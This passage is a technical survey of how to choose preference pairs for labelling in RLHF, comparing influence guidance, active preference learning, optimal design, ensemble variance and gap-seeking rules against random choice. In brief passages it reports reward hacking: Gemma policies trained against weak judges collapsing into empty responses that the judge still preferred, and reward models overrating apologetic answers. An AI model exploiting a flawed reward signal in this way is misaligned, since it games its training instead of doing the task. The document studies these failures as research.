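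Some rollouts with negative influence concerned unrelated tasks, such as mathematics when the goal was harmlessness. Others had the wrong reward. When a user asked how to humiliate someone with a joke, the policy recommended kindness and respect, but the reward model scored the response −1.02, and the rollout's influence was −0.53. InfOES discards such a rollout, but a team refining its reward model might send it to an annotator. Checking rollouts with negative influence would not catch every error, because the same reward model scores the validation responses. If it overrates apologies everywhere, the gradients of apologetic rollouts will align with the validation gradient, and those rollouts will appear helpful.

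The method can still outperform standard training when some of its validation prompts come from unrelated tasks. On the mixed dataset, standard training reached a test reward of 2.41. The method reached 2.92 with clean prompts, 2.60 when a quarter of them came from unrelated tasks, and 2.36 when half did.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole prompts in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. The main obstacle there is the time needed to generate fresh responses, which was 320 seconds per batch, compared with 36 seconds to compute the batch's gradients. Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's gradient from responses that the starting policy generated before training. Training on the most influential 10 per cent of prompts in each stage made a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learn 2.66 times as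 fast, measured in training steps. The stored responses become less representative as the policy changes, and the method relies on the KL penalty to keep the difference small.

### Samples without labels

The studies of reward models above all scored pairs that already had labels. Choosing pairs for annotators is harder, because the gradient of a preference loss depends on which response wins. Let p be the reward model's probability that response A beats response B, g the validation gradient, and d = ∇r(A) − ∇r(B). One training step on the pair would change the validation loss by about

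η (1 − p) g·d if A wins, or −η p g·d if B wins

The two possible labels always change the validation loss in opposite directions. Suppose that p = 0.8 and η g·d = −1. A label for A would lower the loss by 0.2, and a label for B would raise it by 0.8. Weighting these changes by the reward model's own probabilities gives 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. This average is zero for every pair and every value of p, so it cannot be used to rank pairs.

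If annotators actually choose A with probability q, the expected change is

η (q − p) g·d

The first factor, q − p, is the reward model's error on the pair, and g·d measures how much correcting it would affect the validation set. Gradients give g·d without a label, but not q − p, which uncertainty estimates are meant to predict.

A common workaround is to guess the label. Choosing the response that the reward model already prefers takes little extra work, but if the model is confidently wrong, the estimated influence is small and has the wrong sign. Another model can supply the label, though its mistakes will affect the selection. A third option is to use the expected size of the change, 2p(1 − p) · η |g·d|, and ignore its direction. This favours pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5, including those on which people disagree.

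Reward models trained on ratings have the same problem. The gradient of the squared error (r − t)² is 2(r − t)∇r, which depends on the unknown rating t. Guessing that t equals the model's own prediction makes the gradient zero. Optimal-design selection avoids guessing by using only curvature, which for a linear Bradley-Terry model is the same whichever response wins. A procedure that filters unlabelled rollouts by uncertainty and then ranks them by influence still needs either a guessed label or a loss that does not require one.

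## Choosing which samples to label, and whether it beats random choice

A selection rule uses estimates such as uncertainty to choose which pairs the annotators label. The baseline for every rule is random choice, which needs no computation and spreads the labels across the policy's outputs. Experiments published in 2026 give conflicting results on whether selection is worthwhile. In one, a system that chose its own comparisons matched ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels. In another, random choice did better than selection in most settings and took a twentieth of the time per training cycle.

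### What makes a pair worth labelling

Many selection rules use two numbers for each pair of responses. The lead is the estimated difference between their scores, and the margin of error is how far the true difference could plausibly be from that estimate. The four pairs in this table are invented.

| Pair | Lead | Margin of error | Range of win probability | Margin of error minus lead | Lead plus margin of error |
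|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.42 | −0.3 | 4.7 |
| D | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | −3.9 | 5.1 |

Pair A is closest to a tie, but its lead is already well measured, so a label would add little. Pair C has the largest margin of error, but its lead is positive across the whole range, so the likely winner is clear. The chance that the first response wins pair B could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.95.

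Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind select pairs like B. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and the annotator sees the pair with the largest variance in preference probability:

chosen pair = argmax over (y, y') of Var_k( p_k(y beats y' | x) )

The variance is measured across the heads of an ensemble, and a label will match some heads' predictions better than others'. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so choosing between them would teach the reward model nothing about sentiment. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

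Active preference learning, which Muldrew and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures the policy's uncertainty instead. It first looks for prompts on which the policy's responses have high entropy, estimated from M sampled responses as

H(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σ log π(y_m | x)

From those prompts, it then takes the pairs with the largest absolute lead, like pair D. The scores are the policy's implicit rewards under DPO. A label that contradicts a large lead causes a large correction. With a lead of 4, the gradient of the preference loss is 55 times as large when the annotator disagrees with the model as when they agree.

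Both steps have weaknesses. Entropy is high wherever there are many ways to word an answer, even when it is clear which answer is better. It is also higher for prompts that call for long answers, unless the log-probabilities are averaged over tokens. The implicit rewards are all zero before the first update, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. Later in training, an answer with a much higher implicit reward than the other is usually the better one, so most of the selected labels only confirm what the model already predicts. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) suggest in *ActiveDPO* that this is why the rule did well early in training on Llama 2 but then fell below random choice.

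### Optimal design

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements that pin down a model's parameters with as few observations as possible. For a reward model with a linear head, let z be the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair. The labelled pairs then carry the information

H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that one response wins. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true parameters could lie. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over all the pairs. The effect of one more pair on the determinant has a simple form:

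det( H + p(1 − p) z zᵀ ) = det(H) · ( 1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z )

The term zᵀH⁻¹z is the squared uncertainty from the Bayesian last layer, so the best next pair to label is roughly the one whose winner the fitted head predicts least precisely.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these designs look only at the size of the margin of error. They would keep spending labels on pair C, whose winner is already clear. Their own rule picks the pair with the largest

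margin of error − |lead|

which selects B. A negative value means that the interval around the lead excludes zero and the pair needs no more labels.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels when a few comparisons are much closer than the rest. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small true lead ε and the others with a true lead of 1. A rule based on the margin of error alone spreads labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to rank them all correctly. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

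The theory counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. But a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's is preferred only 52.5 per cent of the time, and a policy that chooses the worse one loses very little. Much of the reduction in labels therefore comes from ranking close pairs correctly, which matters less for the policy than for ranking accuracy.

Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a linear head on frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and collected labels in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice and four other rules. The D-optimal rule did well at first and then levelled off, while choosing the pairs with the closest predicted rewards started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used the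 reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At all three label budgets, two larger reward models scored the picks made with their rule higher on average than those made with any other rule, though some confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they leave open how much a better reward model improves one.

Training changes a large network's embedding, so Lin and colleagues replaced z with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards, compressed to 8,192 numbers and scaled to equal length. In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule chose 50 of the 3,000 pairs from these. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion on summarisation and long-form question answering. Policies trained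 on the chosen pairs generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs. The differences were smaller for larger models, and on summarisation with Llama 2 the rewards under the different rules were nearly equal by the last round. A reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

Liu and colleagues caution that these methods depend on a local approximation to the reward model, whose quality for deep networks researchers have not fully studied. Most designs also aim for an accurate reward model, which is only a means to a better policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead derives its design from the resulting policy's performance and is, by its own account, the first work to do so for a fixed pool of comparisons in RLHF.

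### Likely winners and large gaps

Other rules come from research on duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly compares pairs of options to find the best one. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the best response under each. This concentrates the labels on responses that may be excellent, which makes more sense if users see the responses during data collection than if the only purpose is to train a model.

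*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for selecting samples against random choice. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models from 12 families wrote one response each. An ensemble of small heads estimated every response's reward and uncertainty, a rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The ensemble learned from the new labels before the next batch.

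They also proposed two rules for picking pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose lead plus margin of error is largest, which is D in the table of invented pairs. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response under one random draw of the reward function with the worst under another.

The researchers compared the resulting datasets by using each to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table shows gains over that model in the policy's average score on four benchmarks and in the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

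| Rule | Pair it looks for | Gain in policy | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of win probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe winner and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | A likely winner and a likely loser | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

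Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, every rule that selected for uncertainty or for two good responses produced a worse policy than random choice. The two rules that selected for large gaps did much better, and policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Most of the advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. Without that benchmark, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random choice.

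Pairs with a large gap can work well even though a label may seem most valuable when its outcome is uncertain, because DPO trains the policy on the two responses themselves. A good response paired with a poor one gives the policy a clear example to move towards and another to move away from, even if the label was predictable, while two excellent responses give it a weak and noisy signal. The pool must also contain pairs with large gaps, and 30 models of very different ability produce more of them than one policy can.

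For reward models, the rules differed less. Random choice did better than both rules that favoured good responses. InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, just short of the threshold, and DeltaUCB beat it by 0.061. InfoMax's result may also understate how much selecting by uncertainty can help, because its range, like the bounds in *RewardUQ*, leaves out the covariance between the two scores. The saving in labels was also smaller, as reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

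### Diversity within a batch

Annotators usually label pairs in batches, so each batch has to be chosen before its labels are known. Scoring each pair separately and taking the highest scorers can fill the batch with near-duplicates. If the reward model's predictions are uncertain for answers that open with an apology, the top 50 pairs may all contain such an answer, even though a few labels would be enough to resolve the uncertainty.

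Optimal design can allow for this because its uncertainty does not depend on what the labels are. Suppose a simplified design gives every pair the same weight, and pair P has a squared uncertainty u² of 1.0. Once P is in the batch, the squared uncertainty of an identical pair falls to

u² / (1 + u²) = 0.5

An unrelated pair with a squared uncertainty of 0.6 keeps that value and becomes a better second choice than the duplicate, which originally scored higher. Lin and colleagues update their matrix this way after every selection, before any annotator has seen the selected pair.

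An ensemble's variance does not fall until its heads have learned from the new labels, so ensemble rules need another safeguard against repetition within a batch. Asghari and colleagues take only one pair per prompt, and each batch covers 64 different prompts. This prevents the most obvious repetition, but the same fault can still appear under many prompts.

A selection rule can do badly if the samples it chooses lack diversity. Zhao and Jun built an artificial problem with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, in which all the hard pairs shared one feature. A rule that chose the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50–50 used most of the labels on that feature. This left so much uncertainty about the easy pairs that the rule did far worse than the others.

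Melikidze and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method that always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best DPO policy, with a gain of 0.137, but the reward model gained only 0.100, about a third as much as with random pairs. They attribute this to the narrow range of responses. A reward model trained on responses from only two models may learn to tell those models apart, which is of little use for scoring responses from a third.

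### Uncertainty where good policies go

If no good policy would write either response in a pair, the pair may not be worth labelling, even if the reward model is uncertain about it and it is unlike every earlier pair. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) make this argument precise in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. They study a fixed dataset of actions without rewards, of which a team can label only a small part. A reward model learns from those labels and predicts the missing rewards, and a policy then learns from the completed dataset.

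The reward model is deliberately pessimistic. With high probability, its estimate is never above the true reward and never more than 2ασ below it. Here σ is the uncertainty at that point, and α is a constant that sets the confidence level. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that training produces. The argument has three steps.

1. Because the estimates are never too high, the true value of π̂ is at least its estimated value.
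2. Training makes the estimated value of π̂ nearly as high as that of π*. The shortfall, Γ, depends on the fixed dataset and not on which parts have labels.
3. The estimated value of π* is below its true value only because of uncertainty about the things that π* itself does.

Together these give

value(π*) − value(π̂) ≤ Γ + ( 2α / (1 − γ) ) · √( average of σ² over what π* does )

where γ is the discount on later rewards. New labels can reduce only the last term, and there only the uncertainty along the best policy's own path counts.

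Nobody knows that path in advance, so the method estimates it. It fits a policy to the current labels, finds the situations to which that policy assigns the highest value, and calculates how likely each unlabelled sample is to lead there. The score multiplies this reachability ρ by a term for uncertainty:

score = ρ · σ² / (1 + σ²)

A sample with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.001 scores 0.0005. One with σ² = 0.25 and ρ = 0.01 scores 0.002, so the annotator labels it first even though it is less uncertain.

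Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on navigation and movement tasks. The table shows the percentage of distinct states that needed a label before the policy reached 95 per cent of the performance it had when every reward was known. The results are averages over 50 trials.

| Task | Random | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2.25 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
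| Large maze | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.51 | 0.15 |
| Simulated running robot | 7.06 | 2.49 | 4.10 | 0.71 |

In the mazes, choosing samples by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random, but combining uncertainty with reachability cut the number of labels by a factor of 11 to 19. Unlike RLHF, these tasks used exact rewards for single steps as labels, a fixed dataset, and no language models.

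The idea still partly applies. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/τ ). A response is therefore relevant if the SFT model could plausibly write it and its true reward is high. Drawing candidates from the current policy, as Asghari and colleagues do, is a rough way to get relevant responses.

However, the argument depends on the pessimistic estimate. An ordinary reward model can also score responses too highly, in which case the first step fails and the bound needs another term for how much the model overrates the responses of π̂. This is the error behind overoptimisation. A team that trains on ordinary scores should therefore look for uncertainty in the current policy's responses as well as in those an ideal policy would write.

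An earlier study from the same group, *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), also supports labelling bad outcomes. It searched small environments for the best possible set of states to label. The best sets covered the most rewarding paths, nearby states from which a policy could recover after a mistake, and traps it had to learn to avoid.

No simple rule for choosing which states to label worked well in every environment. In an environment with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling a random half of the states gave an average return of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for every rule based on how often states appeared or how valuable they seemed. Those rules missed the passage because it rarely appeared in the data. In a task with a cliff edge, random choice was usually the worst.

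### A tenfold saving with online updates

Asghari and colleagues ran the largest test of selection in a full RLHF system. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other everyday uses. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels in place of human annotators. It drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy.

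They compared four ways of collecting and using the labels:

| Version | Who writes the responses | When the models update | How it picks a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT model | Once, after all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Random pair out of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Pair with the largest variance out of 16 responses |

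The last version added 100 ensemble heads, which increased the parameter count by well under 5 per cent. Quality was the average probability that the simulated annotator would prefer the policy's response to the SFT model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed selection matched the quality that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

That tenfold saving combines two changes. Moving from offline to online training gives the reward model labels on the current policy's responses, which would help even if the pairs were random. Only the difference between the last two versions measures the effect of selection. Information-directed selection performed clearly better, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online updates and selection each bring large gains, but they don't report how many labels selection saves on its own. The comparison is reasonably clean because,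 although the information-directed version also had a larger main head, larger heads did not improve the other versions.

Online training had a problem of its own. After enough batches, the win rate of earlier online methods collapsed. Stopping at an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. The researchers instead added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy:

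signal for y = p(y beats y') − 1/2 + ε

Without ε, the signals for the two responses in a pair cancel out. If p is 0.6, the better response gets +0.1 and the other −0.1. With an illustrative ε of 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08, so on balance the update makes the policy's own responses more probable. The paper shows that this prevents the collapse but does not explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability does not control what replaces it, and many such updates can move the policy towards text that nobody has compared. The online version also used ε, so ε cannot explain the advantage of selection.

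The policy could also move away from the SFT model over time, because the KL penalty measured its distance from a running average of its recent parameters. A similar moving reference produced most of the gain in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with refitted reward models.

The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each version's win rate w after n labels with

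w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

and extended the curves to the point where a million selected labels would match a billion offline ones. The experiments stopped at about 200,000. Together, the tenfold and 1,000-fold figures imply that b is roughly 2.2 times as large with selection as without it. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold. The formula also brings every win rate to 100 per cent eventually, which leaves no room for a plateau or for overoptimisation at larger scales.

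The measured tenfold saving is better supported, although the same model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. The researchers also say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their work.

### Where random choice was hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active preference learning, the rule based on entropy and large leads. The study used online DPO (DPO on fresh responses from the current policy), so there was no separate reward model to refine.

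The policies were Gemma (2 billion parameters), Qwen3 (1.7 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They learned from 10,000 examples each of harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges that supplied the labels ranged in quality from a small, easily fooled DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5. For every trained policy, the researchers measured the win rate against the SFT model, according to the judge, and the change in accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

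Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs. Win rates are in per cent and accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
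|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6 | 72.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma 2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
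| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Selection did best with Gemma on harmlessness. With either the Beaver or the DeBERTa judge, benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 points on average with random pairs but barely changed with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile models.

The evidence for that is thin. The standard deviations across the three random runs were 14 to 16 points, larger than the average falls, which suggests that only one run in each group collapsed. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma lost as much accuracy with selected pairs as with random ones. With Llama and DeBERTa, only the selected pairs led to a large average fall.

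These collapses are severe cases of overoptimisation. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still rated them better than the SFT model's responses more than 70 per cent of the time. Choosing different pairs cannot correct a judge that rewards empty responses.

Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random choice, because the rule requires generating and scoring extra responses. The extra time is hard to justify when an automatic judge supplies labels almost for free. It matters less with human annotators, whose time would usually cost far more than three minutes on one GPU.

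### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because they used different rules for choosing samples. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and neither of its two steps measures what a reward model has failed to learn. Lin and colleagues found the same rule unreliable in their DPO experiments, where a rule based on optimal design did better. Oh and colleagues' negative result is therefore good evidence against choosing by entropy and large leads, but weaker evidence against choosing by disagreement within an ensemble.

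A reward model also lets one label influence many comparisons. In Asghari and colleagues' system, each batch of 64 labels updated the reward model, which then compared up to 256 pairs of responses to train the policy. An informative label could improve all of those comparisons, whereas in online DPO a label affects the policy only through the pair that the annotator saw. When Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model, it performed better than with offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online version.

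Selecting pairs to label can still help without a reward model, as Lin and colleagues' results show, but the best pairs may be different. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO benefited from pairs with large gaps in quality, while a reward model also needs variety. Preferring large gaps failed for Oh and colleagues, who drew all their candidates from one small policy and used that same policy to estimate the gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* drew candidates from 30 models and scored them with a separate ensemble.

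Oh and colleagues suggest that modern base models are strong enough to need little steering, so any reasonable sample of their responses will do. Lin and colleagues also saw smaller differences between selection rules on larger models. But the policies that gained most from selection had 8 and 9 billion parameters, more than any that Oh and colleagues trained, so model strength alone cannot explain the results. The best data also depend on the model. When Lin and colleagues gave two versions of Gemma different supervised training, the preference dataset that was best for one was the worst for the other. Pairs selected for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

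The label budget matters because early labels improve the reward model the most. Lin and colleagues used only 50 labels per round, and the D-optimal rule in Zhao and Jun's experiment had its advantage near the start. With a large budget, random choice also covers the common kinds of response. It takes much longer to cover rare kinds, and optimisation may be making some of those more common in the policy's output.

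The judge is the hardest of these factors to assess. All the language-model experiments used automatic labels, except Zhao and Jun's accuracy test, which used recorded human choices. Most also used the same or a similar judge for the final score. Random choice won every comparison that used a GPT-5 judge, whereas selection appeared to help Gemma when the judges were weaker or more specialised. An automatic judge labels difficult comparisons as readily as easy ones, but people may not, and rules that select uncertain comparisons will send them more of the difficult ones.

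The most relevant comparison for a team refining a reward model during RLHF is between Asghari and colleagues' two online versions. Choosing pairs by the variance in preference probability did better, but the result comes from one system with a simulated annotator. A team could easily repeat the comparison on a small scale by splitting the prompts in two, choosing pairs by variance in one half and at random in the other, refitting a copy of the reward model on each half's labels, and testing both copies on the same random sample of fresh pairs.

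## Labelling the selected samples and refitting the reward model

A label can improve the reward model only if it is more reliable than the model's own ranking. Selected pairs are less likely to get such labels, because pairs that are hard for a reward model to rank are often hard for annotators too. The refitted model must also keep the rankings that were already correct, and a batch of difficult pairs contains little information about those.

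### People, a stronger model, or both

One way to save human labour is to let a language model label everything and have people correct its likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for every pair. They then rank the pairs by margin, which is the reward model's score for GPT-4o's preferred response minus its score for the other response. A large margin means the label fits a pattern in many other pairs, while a small or negative one suggests a difficult pair or a wrong label.

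The method automatically flips GPT-4o's labels for the pairs at the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model contradicts them most strongly. People label the pairs just above these. The method then trains the next reward model on four copies of each human-labelled pair and on the pairs whose leads are large enough to trust GPT-4o's labels. The researchers ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4 per cent of that quarter per round.

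On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent with GPT-4o alone to 89.6 per cent when humans labelled 6 per cent of the full dataset. On TL;DR summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent when humans labelled 7 per cent. The final reward model then relabelled the full dataset for DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the resulting policy's responses to the SFT model's.

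| Labels used for DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The experiment took its "human" labels from the datasets and used no annotators. Before the labels were used, 20 to 25 per cent of the original choices were changed to match the predictions of a reward model trained on the same datasets. A reward model can learn such labels unusually well, and its predictions would probably match real annotators' choices less often.

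The choice of pairs may also explain less of the gain than it seems. In a test that started with a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent. Without the extra copies and the removal of doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8 per cent, even though people still labelled selected pairs. *RLTHF* does not describe applying these two steps when people labelled randomly chosen pairs, so the comparison with random choice may mostly measure the effect of the steps.

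*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to compare responses during reinforcement learning. The first is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It reads both responses together and outputs the difference in their rewards directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant in individual rewards. Its last layer estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much the pair differs from the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges which response is better or declares a tie.

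On RM-Bench, a test built to mislead reward models with differences in style, sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

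The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones. Sending it 26.7 per cent of the pairs took 2,200 seconds when they were uncertain and 1,979 seconds when they were random, compared with 5,642 seconds for sending all of them. Selecting uncertain pairs still gave more accuracy for the time spent.

The effect on the policy was smaller. With about 18 per cent of comparisons sent to the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent with random routing and 28.1 per cent without a judge. The judge's verdicts went straight into the policy updates and did not change the reward model, so each verdict corrected only one comparison. The researchers suggest refitting the reward model on the verdicts, which could also correct similar comparisons later, but they did not test this.

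People can be more accurate than an AI rater on the cases it is unsure about, even if they are less accurate overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked an AI rater and human raters whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI rater gave up to 50 verdicts per sentence after searching the web, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, against 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result.

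Showing people the evidence that the AI rater had found raised the combined figure to 91.3 per cent. Also showing them the AI rater's reasoning and verdict made them more likely to accept its mistakes. Once people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

Sending only the cheaper judge's uncertain samples to a more expensive labeller misses the judge's confident errors. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reserves part of the labelling budget for these. The policy answers each reasoning problem several times, and its most and least common answers form a preference pair. An expert labeller checks the pairs for problems on which the policy's answers agree least, and some for problems on which they largely agree but which are unlike those with verified labels. After four rounds on school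 mathematics, one policy's accuracy had risen from 23.5 to 43.6 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent when the pairs to label were chosen at random. *CoAct* also trains on new problems that the policy writes, so the figures do not isolate the value of checking confident labels. A team refining a reward model could similarly show annotators some high-scoring responses that the ensemble agrees on but that resemble nothing in the labelled data.

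The same paper's theory indicates how much a cheap label is worth. If each label is wrong with probability ε, regardless of the pair, then N of them are worth about

N(1 − 2ε)²

correct labels. At an error rate of 20 per cent, 10,000 cheap labels are worth 3,600 correct ones. The formula is too generous to a judge with a consistent bias, such as a liking for long answers, because extra labels then reinforce the error.

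### Preference pairs and absolute scores

Annotators can compare two responses or give each response a score, for example from 1 to 5. The reward model is trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and on a score t usually with the squared error (r(x, y) − t)². A score needs only a single rollout, and it gives the reward a fixed zero point. But Xu, Lu and colleagues point out that good scores take more labour and need precise criteria, so they are scarcer than comparisons.

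A reward model that learned from comparisons does not score responses on the annotators' rating scale, so training it directly on their ratings can distort its rankings. Suppose the model's scores for the policy's responses range from −3 to 2, and an annotator gives the lowest rating, 1, to a response that the model scores −2. The squared error is (−2 − 1)² = 9, and training will raise the bad response's score towards 1. Better responses that were not labelled have no such target, so the bad response may end up ranked above them.

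The team can rescale each rating t to a + b·t, choosing a and b so that the rescaled ratings have the same average and spread as the reward model's scores. This does not remove the separate constant that Bradley-Terry training allows in the scores for each prompt. The next section describes a procedure that maps the ratings to quantiles of the reward model's scores. A simpler solution is to collect ratings for two responses to the same prompt and treat the higher-rated one as the winner, which discards ties and the size of the gap between the ratings.

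Verdicts from a stronger model must also be put on a numerical scale. Xu, Lu and colleagues convert a win into a lead of log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is a small number, and a tie into a lead of zero. If ε is 0.01, every win becomes a lead of 4.6, however much better the winning response is.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response. The same researchers multiply the Bradley-Terry loss by this strength, on a scale from 1 to 3, so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models the degrees of preference directly and finds that the reward model becomes less confident about subtle differences. Graded labels add a new kind of noise, since an annotator can choose the better response but report the wrong strength.

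### Close calls and contested preferences

Even a selection rule that measures epistemic uncertainty favours close calls. The variance in preference probability is roughly

p²(1 − p)² × variance of the lead

where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. If two pairs have equally uncertain leads, the one with p = 0.5 has almost eight times the variance of the one with p = 0.9. Rules that look for large gaps in quality, such as those that Melikidze and colleagues proposed, choose pairs that should be easier to label.

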